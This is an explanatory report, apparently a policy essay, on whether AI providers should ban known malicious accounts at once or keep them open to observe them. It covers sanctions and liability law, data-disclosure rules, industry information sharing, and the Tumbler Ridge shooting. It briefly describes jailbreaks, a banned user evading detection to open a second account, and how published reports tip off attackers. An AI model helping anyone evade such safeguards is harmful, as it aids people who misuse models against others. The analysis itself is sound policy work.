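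The effect of a ban would be easiest to study in influence operations, because outsiders can count many of the posts. Researchers could record an operation's weekly output for some months before and after a ban, as the denial-of-service studies did with attacks. They would need the date of the ban, which companies often leave out, and would have to separate the ban's effect from the effect of social media companies removing the same operation's accounts. In the Takaichi campaign, for example, OpenAI found a status report claiming that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Outside studies would miss most of the output of espionage or biological research, because it never becomes public.

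## What does the law say about leaving a known malicious account open?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule requiring AI providers to ban a malicious account as soon as they recognise it. Leaving the account open can still break the law, mainly laws on sanctions, terrorism and helping people commit crimes. Most of these laws predate chatbots, and no court appears to have ruled on a provider that knowingly left an account open to watch its user. Lawyers therefore have to reason from cases about social networks, email services and internet providers.

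### Sanctions and support for terrorism

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of blocked persons. American companies may not do business with or provide services to anyone on the list, or generally any entity that listed people together own by half or more. OFAC can impose civil penalties even if the company didn't know who its customer was. A provider that learns it has been serving a blocked person may therefore already owe a penalty, and it commits a crime if it then wilfully keeps the account open.

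Sanctions law exempts trade in information such as books and films, and OFAC has licensed some online communication services for users in countries such as Iran. But the information exemption covers only material that was fully created by the time of the transaction, so it seems to exclude most of what a model writes on request. No court has decided how the exemption applies to AI output.

The ban on material support for terrorism is stricter still. It is a crime to knowingly provide services or expert assistance to a group that the State Department has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation. Prosecutors must show that the provider knew the group was designated or engaged in terrorism, but not that the provider wanted to further the group's attacks. The Supreme Court confirmed this in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), which concerned people who wanted to teach such groups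 to resolve disputes peacefully.

These rules make it legally important who is behind an account. The weapons cell in Yemen may have belonged to the Houthis, whom the State Department designated a foreign terrorist organization in March 2025. A provider that believed a cell like this was part of the Houthis and let its model keep writing guidance software for it would risk prosecution, even if watching the account produced useful intelligence. The Secretary of State can approve certain kinds of support, with the Attorney General's agreement, but not support that may be used for terrorist activity.

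A provider can't safely avoid this knowledge by telling its analysts to stop looking. Courts treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. But many malicious users, including most fraudsters and probably many government contractors, aren't on any list. With these users, the provider's main legal risk is liability for helping with a particular crime.

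### Aiding and abetting after Twitter v. Taamneh

Someone who knowingly helps another person commit a wrong can be liable to the victims, and sometimes guilty of a crime. The leading case on online services is Twitter v. Taamneh. Relatives of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because ISIS had used their platforms.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) ruled unanimously for the companies. It defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and noted that the law imposes no general duty to rescue. Courts require more knowledge to hold a defendant liable when it helped less, and can more readily infer conscious participation when the help was direct and extraordinary. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court's view that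 the claim was mostly about a failure to stop ISIS from using the platforms, and that the platforms' recommendation algorithms gave only passive assistance.

An AI provider that watches a known criminal is in a weaker position than Twitter was, because it has singled out one user and understands his purpose, and its model may be writing his attack code. Courts weigh six factors in deciding whether help was substantial, including the nature and amount of the help, how long it lasted and the helper's state of mind. Running commands inside a victim's network for another week could count for a great deal under this test, while correcting the grammar of a status report would count for little.

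A provider can also be liable without knowing every detail of the plan. The Court said, for example, that people who help others break into a building at night may be liable if the intruders' torches accidentally set it on fire. So a provider that knew a user was breaking into companies probably couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't know which company was next.

A provider's best defence for leaving a known malicious account open would be its motive. Criminal aiding and abetting requires an intention to help the crime succeed, and a provider that watches an operation in order to stop it intends the opposite. That should make prosecution unlikely in most cases. Civil liability is harder to predict, because a jury might find the provider culpable for knowingly supplying the tools, whatever it hoped to learn. No court has decided the question for an AI provider.

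A more recent ruling favours providers, but it concerns copyright. Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. Crouch's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that in Cox v. Sony, decided on March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held that a provider is not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing. The provider must have intended the infringement, which is shown by encouraging it or offering a service tailored to it. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) notes that Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting.

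Unlike the internet connection Cox supplied, an AI model produces the phishing page itself. The ruling also interprets copyright law, so it doesn't directly protect a provider whose user extorts a hospital. But it suggests that the current Court is reluctant to hold a company liable merely for knowing about a customer's conduct and not cutting them off.

Judges can also take the decision away from the provider. In April 2026, after a woman sued OpenAI, a San Francisco judge ruled that the ChatGPT account of her ex-boyfriend, an alleged stalker, must stay blocked. The judge also ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Under such an order, a provider would have to persuade the court before it could reopen the account to observe the user.

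### Reading the conversations and telling the authorities

US law gives a provider more freedom to read a malicious user's conversations than to keep helping that user. Providers' terms of service usually tell users that their chats may be reviewed to enforce the rules. The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 bans unauthorised access to stored communications but exempts the service that stores them, and the Wiretap Act lets providers intercept communications when necessary to protect their rights or property. The Wiretap Act exception fits less well if the provider's real aim is to gather intelligence for someone else.

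Disclosure is more restricted. As Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains, the Stored Communications Act generally bars communication services from revealing the contents of users' messages. The most important exception for dangerous users allows a provider to voluntarily give the contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Other exceptions allow disclosure with the user's consent or where necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property.

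If a hacker's messages reveal a plan to switch off a hospital's equipment tonight, the emergency exception lets the provider call the FBI and hand over the conversation. The Chinese official's status report on harassing Japan's prime minister probably wouldn't qualify, because nobody's life was clearly in danger. The rules are looser for account records such as network addresses and payment details. A provider may give those to another company, but it needs an exception to give them to the US government voluntarily.

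All of this assumes that the Act covers chatbots, which is uncertain. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does, since courts have long treated what people type into a search engine or website form as the contents of a communication, even though only a computer receives it. She also points to a federal warrant for one ChatGPT user's data that cited the Act, but admits that the agent may have just copied a standard template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers at a 2026 privacy conference also thought the Act probably applied, but that its outdated definitions might lead a court to disagree.

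The doubt grew on December 3, 2026, in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The shooter killed eight people in February 2026, about eight months after OpenAI had flagged and closed her ChatGPT account without telling the police. OpenAI wanted to keep her chats sealed, partly because of the Stored Communications Act. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (CityNews, 2026) reported that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release with limited redactions and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to seal court documents, so she did not rule that chatbots in general are outside the Act.

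If other courts went further and held that the Act does not apply, providers could volunteer conversations to the authorities more freely, but the government would lose its power under the Act to make a provider preserve existing records while it seeks a warrant or court order. Preservation lasts 90 days, and the government can request another 90. A preservation request saves evidence that might otherwise expire, so investigators often don't need an open account to protect what a user has already typed. The request doesn't cover future messages or oblige the provider to leave the account open.

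For hacking cases, providers can also rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets companies monitor their own systems for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and protects them from lawsuits over that monitoring, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). It similarly protects companies that share cyber threat indicators with the government and other companies, but they must remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. The Act is about protecting computer systems, so it doesn't help much with a propaganda operation or a missile project.

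These protections may soon end. The law lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension runs only until December 11, 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Some sharing would still be legal after a lapse, but company lawyers would have to justify each disclosure under older laws, which could slow a warning to the next victim.

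### When a government asks the provider to wait

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not from searches by a private company acting on its own. If the FBI asks a provider to leave an account open for two weeks, and the provider acts as the government's agent when it reads the account, that reading may count as a government search and need a warrant.

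United States v. Ackerman (2016) shows that a court can treat a private body as part of the government. A filter at the email company AOL identified one image in a user's email as child sexual abuse material. AOL sent the email, with that image and three other attachments, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that receives such reports under federal law. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments without a warrant. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the centre was a governmental body or, failing that, a government agent. The analyst had also examined more than AOL's filter had, so AOL's earlier private search didn't justify the analyst's warrantless one.

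The court did not hold that AOL itself was an agent. The case matters to AI companies because of the test it applied, under which a court considers whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the searcher meant to help law enforcement or had its own purposes. Other federal courts use similar tests, with some differences in emphasis.

Under this test, a provider that watches an account to find linked accounts and protect its service should remain a private party, even if it later gives the police what it found. An FBI request to delay the ban makes that status harder to argue, although leaving an account open is not itself a search. The provider is most at risk of losing that status if agents tell its analysts what to look for and the analysts read messages they would otherwise have ignored. It could reduce the risk by writing down its own reasons for keeping the account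 open before it contacts the government, and by asking for a warrant if agents want the conversations. The government would ordinarily need a wiretap order to follow new messages as they arrive.

If a court finds that a search was unlawful, it can exclude the conversations from a criminal trial, along with any evidence investigators found through them. Watching an account for a long time could therefore produce excellent intelligence but weaken the prosecution. Exclusion isn't automatic, though. In Ackerman's own case, the appeals court allowed the evidence in 2020 because the investigators had acted in good faith. The defence also matters less for foreign spies. Many of them will never face an American trial, and the Supreme Court held in United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the foreign home of a non-citizen with no voluntary connection to the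 United States.

Courts have also not settled whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot conversations. In Chatrie, a 2026 case about location data stored by Google, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that people give up their privacy simply by handing data to a company whose service they use. Best Lawyers argues that this reasoning also fits prompts typed into ChatGPT or Claude, but that the decision alone won't protect them. But in a February 2026 ruling on attorney-client privilege, Judge Jed Rakoff found that a criminal defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude did not qualify because they were not confidential (O'Melveny, *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling*, 2026).

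A government request also doesn't automatically make it lawful to keep serving the user. An FBI agent can't waive sanctions through an informal request, so a provider that is watching a blocked person should check whether an OFAC licence covers continued service. An informal request may be good evidence that the provider meant no harm, but it wouldn't necessarily defeat a lawsuit by someone the user later harms.

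### Duties to report in the United States

American companies generally have no duty to report a customer's crime. Concealing a known felony is a federal offence called misprision of felony, but courts require active concealment, not just silence. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies share information about threats but doesn't require them to.

Communication services must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, although they don't have to search for it. This duty applies to the same types of service as the Stored Communications Act, so it is also unclear whether it covers chatbots. Companies that hold a blocked person's property, which could include a prepaid balance for API use, must freeze it and report it to OFAC within ten business days. A provider that quietly kept charging new requests to that balance would break this rule as well as the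 ban on services.

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could create a broader duty. Relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). They allege that two OpenAI employees considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the families' suits accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooting as well as failing to warn. After the ban, the shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

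One plaintiff relies on California psychotherapists' duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI argues that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages it reviewed mentioned the school. It also wants a Canadian court to hear the case, and Judge Corley is due to consider that request on December 17, 2026. Similar claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University were also undecided in late November, when OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

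Both disputes concern threats of violence rather than espionage or fraud. But if the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs win, a ban would no longer be enough to protect a provider from liability once it had seen a credible threat to someone's life. Quietly observing the account would look even riskier, because the provider would have kept reading the threats without telling anyone.

State AI laws cover only extreme misuse. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A user's misuse counts mainly when it causes catastrophic harm, such as when a model's expert help with a biological weapon contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.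 New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Neither law would normally require a developer to report a stolen customer database or a network of fake news sites.

### The European Union

EU sanctions forbid companies from making funds or "economic resources" available to listed people, directly or indirectly. Unlike OFAC's rules, they generally give a company a defence if it didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaching them. A company could lose that defence as soon as its analyst attributes an account to a listed person. EU courts have not settled whether access to a chatbot is an economic resource.

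The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives a provider another reason to act once it understands what an account is doing. Companies that host users' information are not liable for illegal content they don't know about, but once they know, they must promptly remove it or disable access to it to keep that protection. A company that loses the protection is not automatically liable, because liability depends on national law. Anthropic publishes transparency reports under the DSA, but no EU court appears to have decided whether private conversations with a chatbot count as hosting.

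If they do, Article 18 contains the clearest duty to report in these laws. A hosting provider that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

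Article 18 requires a provider to report on suspicion alone, even if the crime hasn't happened yet. A provider that sees a user planning an attack in France therefore can't wait until it is certain. But Article 18 doesn't require a ban, so the provider could report the user and leave the account open for a short time. The duty wouldn't cover most propaganda or ordinary fraud. How far it applies is unclear when neither the user nor the likely victims are in the EU, as with the weapons cell in Yemen.

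The DSA makes it harder to justify secretly restricting part of a service. A hosting provider that suspends or ends all or part of its service because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must usually give the user a clear statement of reasons. Quiet observation avoids this requirement because the provider restricts nothing, but secretly cutting off some of the model's abilities might trigger it.

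Data protection law limits how long and for what purpose a provider can watch an account. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company can often justify reading suspicious conversations by its legitimate interest in securing its own service, if the reading is necessary and proportionate. But in Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company could not, in principle, treat sharing information with law enforcement as its own legitimate interest, because that aim was unrelated to its business. A legal obligation such as Article 18 of the Digital Services Act can justify a report, but it would not obviously justify watching for another month for an intelligence agency.

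Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have also been able to send preservation and production orders directly to many online services in another. These orders cover data the service already stores, so, like an American preservation request, they offer an alternative to keeping an account open. Courts will also have to decide whether the orders apply to every chatbot.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. That wording seems broad enough to cover deliberate misuse, although no court has tested it. The Commission's voluntary code of practice gives providers two days to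 make a first report on disrupted infrastructure and ten days for a death, counted from when they learn that their model was involved in the harm. A provider that finds a malicious account before it causes harm would therefore usually have nothing to report under this rule.

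## How does sharing with governments and other companies affect the timing of a ban?

The law seldom requires a provider to report a malicious account, so the provider usually chooses whom to tell about it and when. A ban warns the actor, who may then wipe a server or abandon an email address that another company or the police were about to examine. If the provider tells the company or the police before banning the account, the account stays open while they prepare.

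Different recipients need different information. For the deceptive dating apps, Anthropic published the operation's web domains, a server address and the names of the apps, which anyone can search for. It privately gave Apple and Google the identities the studio used to publish its apps, and details of how the apps got past store review. It also told other AI companies how the studio was using their models. A hacker's victim mainly needs to know which password or token was stolen, and can often act on that without knowing who stole it.

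Some information is safer to share early. A partner can do little at once with a description of an actor's methods, but it may block a web domain within an hour of receiving it, and the actor may notice. Security teams often mark what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that limit who may see it. Those labels don't control when a recipient may act, so some teams add a label from the Permissible Actions Protocol, which specifies whether recipients may do anything the attacker could detect.

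### How tips travel

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers, who probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city, ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as police officers collecting fines. WhatsApp carries messages between scammers and their targets, while OpenAI could see the scammers drafting those messages and doing office work. Some users kept records of employees' debts and disciplinary fines, and apparent detention and escape attempts came up in some conversations. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed further information to other companies and the authorities.

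OpenAI could not determine whether particular workers were captives. If some were, banning the accounts before the police arrived might have led the managers to move people. OpenAI has not published the dates of the lead, the bans or the referral.

OpenAI sent Anthropic the tip about the Kenyan operator. Neither company has said whether OpenAI had closed the returning operator's new ChatGPT accounts by then. If it had, the closures warned the operator while Anthropic was still searching. If it hadn't, OpenAI knowingly left the accounts open, which may have helped Anthropic but also let the operator keep using ChatGPT.

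In the Central African Republic case, the tip came from INPACT, the group behind All Eyes on Wagner. The project had reported that Wagner, the Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the radio station in 2017. INPACT also independently confirmed who was involved, which Anthropic might have struggled to do from conversations alone. If a ban follows soon after outside researchers have asked questions in Bangui, the operator may start looking for the people who talked to them.

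### Banning an actor from several services at once

Simultaneous bans partly address displacement, since an actor who loses every account on the same day has no familiar service to move to. The dating-app studio used Claude for its personas, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image-editing model for profile pictures. If Anthropic alone had banned the studio, it would still have had the other two models and might have used one of them for its personas. Anthropic worked with other AI companies to disrupt the studio's use of their models, but hasn't said whether the bans happened at the same time.

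To act together, companies have to match accounts that may share no name, email address or payment card. Each company also needs enough evidence from its own service to justify a ban, and they must agree on a time and keep it secret.

Suppose provider A identifies an actor today and provider B needs a week to find and confirm the same actor's accounts. If A waits, both can ban the accounts at the same time, but the actor can use A's model for another week. That may be acceptable if the operation writes tweets that almost nobody reads, but it would be reckless with the ShinyHunters affiliates, who could take over a victim's systems within hours.

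Provider A could instead ban the actor today and warn B to look for new activity. The actor might then reveal his accounts at B by suddenly using them more. This is a little like the police operation in which AlphaBay's customers moved to Hansa, but B would have to decide how long to let the new activity continue. The plan fails if the actor switches to a model running on his own computers.

A coordinated response may achieve little. In the case of the virologists' platform, Anthropic informed the affected AI companies when it banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. If those companies first heard of the platform from Anthropic's notice, they still had to investigate while its developers were already sending biology requests to more permissive models.

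Competition law may also make companies cautious about sharing. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks for clear guidance on what AI developers can share under antitrust and export-control law. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the antitrust problem a myth, because US regulators have held for over two decades that legitimate sharing of cyber threat information is lawful. That argument is persuasive for technical data such as web domains. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer is more sensitive, so it is probably safer for each company to decide on its own whether to ban, even if they coordinate the timing.

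### The Frontier Model Forum and government channels

Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about three subjects. The first is weaknesses in frontier models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The second is attempts to gain unauthorised access to the models or manipulate them, and the shared information can include details of the actors responsible. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

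This scope is narrower than the range of cases in companies' threat reports. It seems to cover a distillation campaign run through thousands of fake accounts, or an attempt to manipulate a model into helping with a pathogen. It doesn't obviously cover a romance scam or a batch of Kenyan tweets, so OpenAI may have sent its tip to Anthropic directly.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared material, including improving detection systems and building profiles of threat actors. The list doesn't mention coordinating bans. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information on security vulnerabilities. It gives no figures, and outsiders can't tell how often members share information about a particular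 actor. The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier AI companies and is still exploring how to share with governments.

The US government has several channels for sharing information, but none seems designed mainly for malicious AI accounts. The closest is probably the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the government can find and notify victims, and disrupt an adversary's infrastructure, using information that companies volunteer. A provider that is still watching an account would want to know about such a disruption beforehand, because the actor will notice when a server disappears.

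The Trump administration also planned an information-sharing centre for the AI industry. In early 2026 a CISA official said that a draft memo was under government review and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In April the White House promised in a memo to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, according to Just Security. In June, Meserole told Congress that many developers already had direct voluntary channels with the government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that strengthening these would be faster than building new institutions. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes the government's newest channel, Gold Eagle, as a way to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, which is a different problem.

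The Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear that sharing will lead to penalties or lawsuits. A cautious provider might therefore ban an account before telling anyone about it, even when waiting would help the investigation. If the provider tells an agency about the account on Monday, it creates a dated record of what it knew. If the account is still open on Friday and someone has suffered a loss, that record could help the victim's lawyer.

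### When recipients want different things

In the invented case of the fake foreign-ministry sign-in page, the police would want evidence tying the five accounts to a person. They can often get it from stored records, so they may not mind a quick ban. An intelligence service might prefer to leave the accounts open for months to learn what else the attackers want. The diplomats on the list need to know today that someone is trying to steal their passwords.

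Warning the targets can alert the attackers and undermine a long period of quiet observation. If all the diplomats change their passwords on the same afternoon, the attackers will probably guess why. The ministry could disguise the change as routine maintenance, but only if it knew about the attack. A provider that tells only the intelligence service is trusting it to pass the warning on, but the service may have a reason to wait.

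Threat reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't seem to mention a government asking for a ban to be delayed. This is only weak evidence that governments don't ask, since an agency that did would probably also ask for secrecy. If a provider agrees to a delay, people in other countries may be harmed. For example, an American agency might learn a great deal from watching an account while the account's user attacks companies in Brazil, which had no part in the decision.

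Close cooperation with one state can also make users elsewhere trust a provider less. In one case, an actor linked to Iran used Claude to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces, and Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities. Few people would object to that, but a foreign official or journalist who uses Claude may wonder what else Anthropic would share with the US government.

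Anthropic can partly answer the charge of taking sides, because it has also exposed operations tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, and to a French advertising agency. In the Emirati case, however, it said it had shared indicators with industry partners and did not mention governments, though it may have informed them too. A provider that tells governments about their adversaries' operations but not their allies' would struggle to convince users that it treats everyone alike.

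### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to tell the police

A provider can ban an account to protect its service without asking the police to protect anyone, and it can refer a user to the police without banning the account. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, after automated tools and human investigators flagged it for possible misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. Staff considered telling the police but decided not to. On February 10, 2026, the shooter killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself, DW reported.

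eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* quotes OpenAI's threshold for referral as a "credible and imminent" plan for serious physical harm, but The Standard quotes it as "credible or imminent". A believable plan without a date would meet only the second version.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack. It found the shooter's second account only when the police published her name, and then gave them that account too, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). She had got past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning. The ban therefore caused OpenAI to lose track of a user it had considered possibly violent, without stopping her from using ChatGPT. Because OpenAI hadn't referred her to the police before the attack, they didn't know about the conversations that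 had worried its staff.

OpenAI changed its position within weeks. On February 26, two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers, its vice-president Ann O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police "if it were discovered today", as quoted in *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to try harder to find the most dangerous users who return after a ban, according to Ground News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack.

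Referral to police matters more than the choice between banning and watching when the user is a lone violent person rather than a spy service or criminal group. Closing an account takes a tool away from a hacker who relies on Claude, but someone planning a shooting doesn't need a chatbot to carry it out. Local police can visit that person, while they can seldom reach an intelligence officer in another country. Watching also adds little, because there is usually no network to map and a clearer threat may come too late or never.

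The evidence is harder to judge for a lone user, though, because it may be only words, and many people write about violence when they are angry or working on a novel. A criminal group leaves servers and stolen data that investigators can check. Suppose reviewers see 2,000 alarming accounts in a year and two of the users will go on to attack someone. Referring every account would send the police to 1,998 people who were never going to hurt anyone, including some in a mental health crisis that a visit could make worse. Referring only the 100 most alarming accounts would spare most of these people but might miss one or both attackers.

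Police may know that a user has a gun or a history of threats, which the provider can't see. This is a reason to refer users to the police at a lower threshold than the provider would choose from the conversations alone, at least where it trusts the police to respond carefully. The provider can usually ban the user immediately after the referral, because it can keep the records.

### What publication gives away

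A banned actor learns that the provider noticed him, and may learn how from a published report. Anthropic's account of the French agency's fake news sites explains how the timing of near-identical articles and a shared hosting identifier exposed the network. The agency can avoid both mistakes next time. Chinese labs that read Anthropic's section on distillation learned which of their techniques the company had recognised, and any lab that hadn't tried those techniques could read a description of them.

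The same details also help defenders. Anthropic published a sample of the agency's roughly 70 sites so that other companies could act against them, and made the full list available separately. OpenAI used an earlier Anthropic report to link two operations by the actor it calls A2Z.

Published indicators can go out of date before anyone reads them. Anthropic observed the dating-app network's server address in April 2026 and published it in September. The Russian espionage group with self-rebuilding malware could make a published description of its files useless even faster. Private sharing gets such indicators to defenders sooner, while public reports are more useful for describing habits that an actor finds hard to change.

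Readers can also misuse a list. In the S2T surveillance case, Anthropic published hashtags that S2T's software tracked and had to explain that the hashtags didn't identify the actor. A platform that missed this explanation might have investigated ordinary Iranians for using them. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries because the people involved were working scientists. It did not accuse them of intending harm, and exposure could endanger them.

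One company's public report can also alert attackers whom another company is still observing. In July 2026, Microsoft described how attackers used hotel Wi-Fi to steal data and deliver malware, a method that Anthropic's September report attributed to the same Russian group. Anthropic hasn't said when it banned the group's accounts. If any were still open in July, their users could have learned from Microsoft that someone had discovered the method. Advance notice of a report would give other companies time to ban the accounts or save the data they need. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions that the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about OpenAI's threat reports, but doesn't mention whether it did so before the reports were public.

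## How can a provider decide in a particular case?

Computer security teams and armed forces had to choose between stopping and watching an adversary long before AI providers did. Their guidance covers much of what a provider has to weigh, but it doesn't settle the choice.

### Advice for organisations under attack

NIST, the US standards body, published a guide in August 2012 for organisations dealing with break-ins to their own computers. Some organisations delay steps that would stop an intrusion from spreading, such as disconnecting a machine, so that they can study the intruder. NIST called this strategy "dangerous" because the intruder could gain more access or break into other systems. It also warned that an organisation that knowingly lets a break-in continue may be liable if the attacker uses its computers to attack someone else.

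In the guide, NIST allowed teams to monitor an attacker only by redirecting him to a sandbox, an isolated environment where he can't reach real systems. Teams were to discuss the idea with their lawyers first. NIST also advised against spending much effort identifying the attacking computer, because the search can be slow and futile and can distract the team from limiting the damage.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide and is less strict. It tells teams to balance quick recovery against "the need to observe the attacker or conduct a more thorough investigation". Its advice on mitigation still warns that an intentional delay can be dangerous and still tells teams to consult the legal department before using a sandbox, but it omits the earlier warning about liability and the flat rule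 against other kinds of monitoring.

NIST may still consider such monitoring unsafe. Nelson and colleagues dropped much of the older guide's practical detail because it changes too quickly for a fixed document, and they may have cut the missing sentences for the same reason. They also give a good reason to investigate before declaring an incident over. A team that checks only superficially how far an intrusion has spread may leave it running elsewhere indefinitely, and a provider that bans the first account it finds and stops looking runs a similar risk.

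NIST wrote its 2012 warning for organisations that mostly put their own data at risk when they delay. The warning applies more strongly to a provider that watches a malicious account, because the provider mostly puts other people at risk. The provider also has no true sandbox. It can block the worst requests, but anything the model writes leaves the provider's computers, and the user can take it anywhere.

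### Intelligence gain and loss

Military planners weigh what they would gain from an operation against the intelligence they would lose. *Information Warfare* (Theohary, McInnis and Rollins, 2016), a briefing for the US Congress, illustrates this "intelligence gain/loss calculation" with an extremist website. Intelligence agencies may want the site to stay up to learn how a group recruits people and incites them to violence. But if something on the site suggests an immediate danger to troops, the military may need to shut it down.

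The Cipher Brief describes how American intelligence left Osama bin Laden's courier, known as al-Kuwaiti, free to keep working and eventually followed him to bin Laden. The case was unusually favourable because the target was more valuable than almost any other and the watchers weren't supplying the courier with anything. Famous cases like this make watching look more successful than it is, because operations that produce nothing or end in an attack are less likely to become well known.

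Comparing a site's threat with its intelligence value also leaves out whether closing the site would reduce the threat. If the group can open another site the next day, the military loses the intelligence and does little to reduce the threat. A provider likewise has to consider whether banning an account would reduce the threat.

### When to use something that may be lost

In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) model a similar choice mathematically. An attacker has a secret way into a target's computers. If he uses it now, the target may notice and close the gap, but if he waits for a more important occasion, the target may find the gap anyway. They compare this with deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy, who might discover the agent before an important occasion comes.

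Two probabilities determine how long the attacker should wait. Persistence is the chance that his way in will still work next year if he doesn't use it, and Stealth is the same chance if he does. In the main example, a die roll sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6. The attacker values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, and using the way in halves the chance that it will still work next year. He should use it whatever the roll if Persistence is 10 per cent, but wait for a 4 or higher if Persistence is 100 per cent.

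Someone deciding when to act should be even more patient if a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. If the stakes are always the same, as they are for a criminal who lives off stolen card details, he should act as soon as he can.

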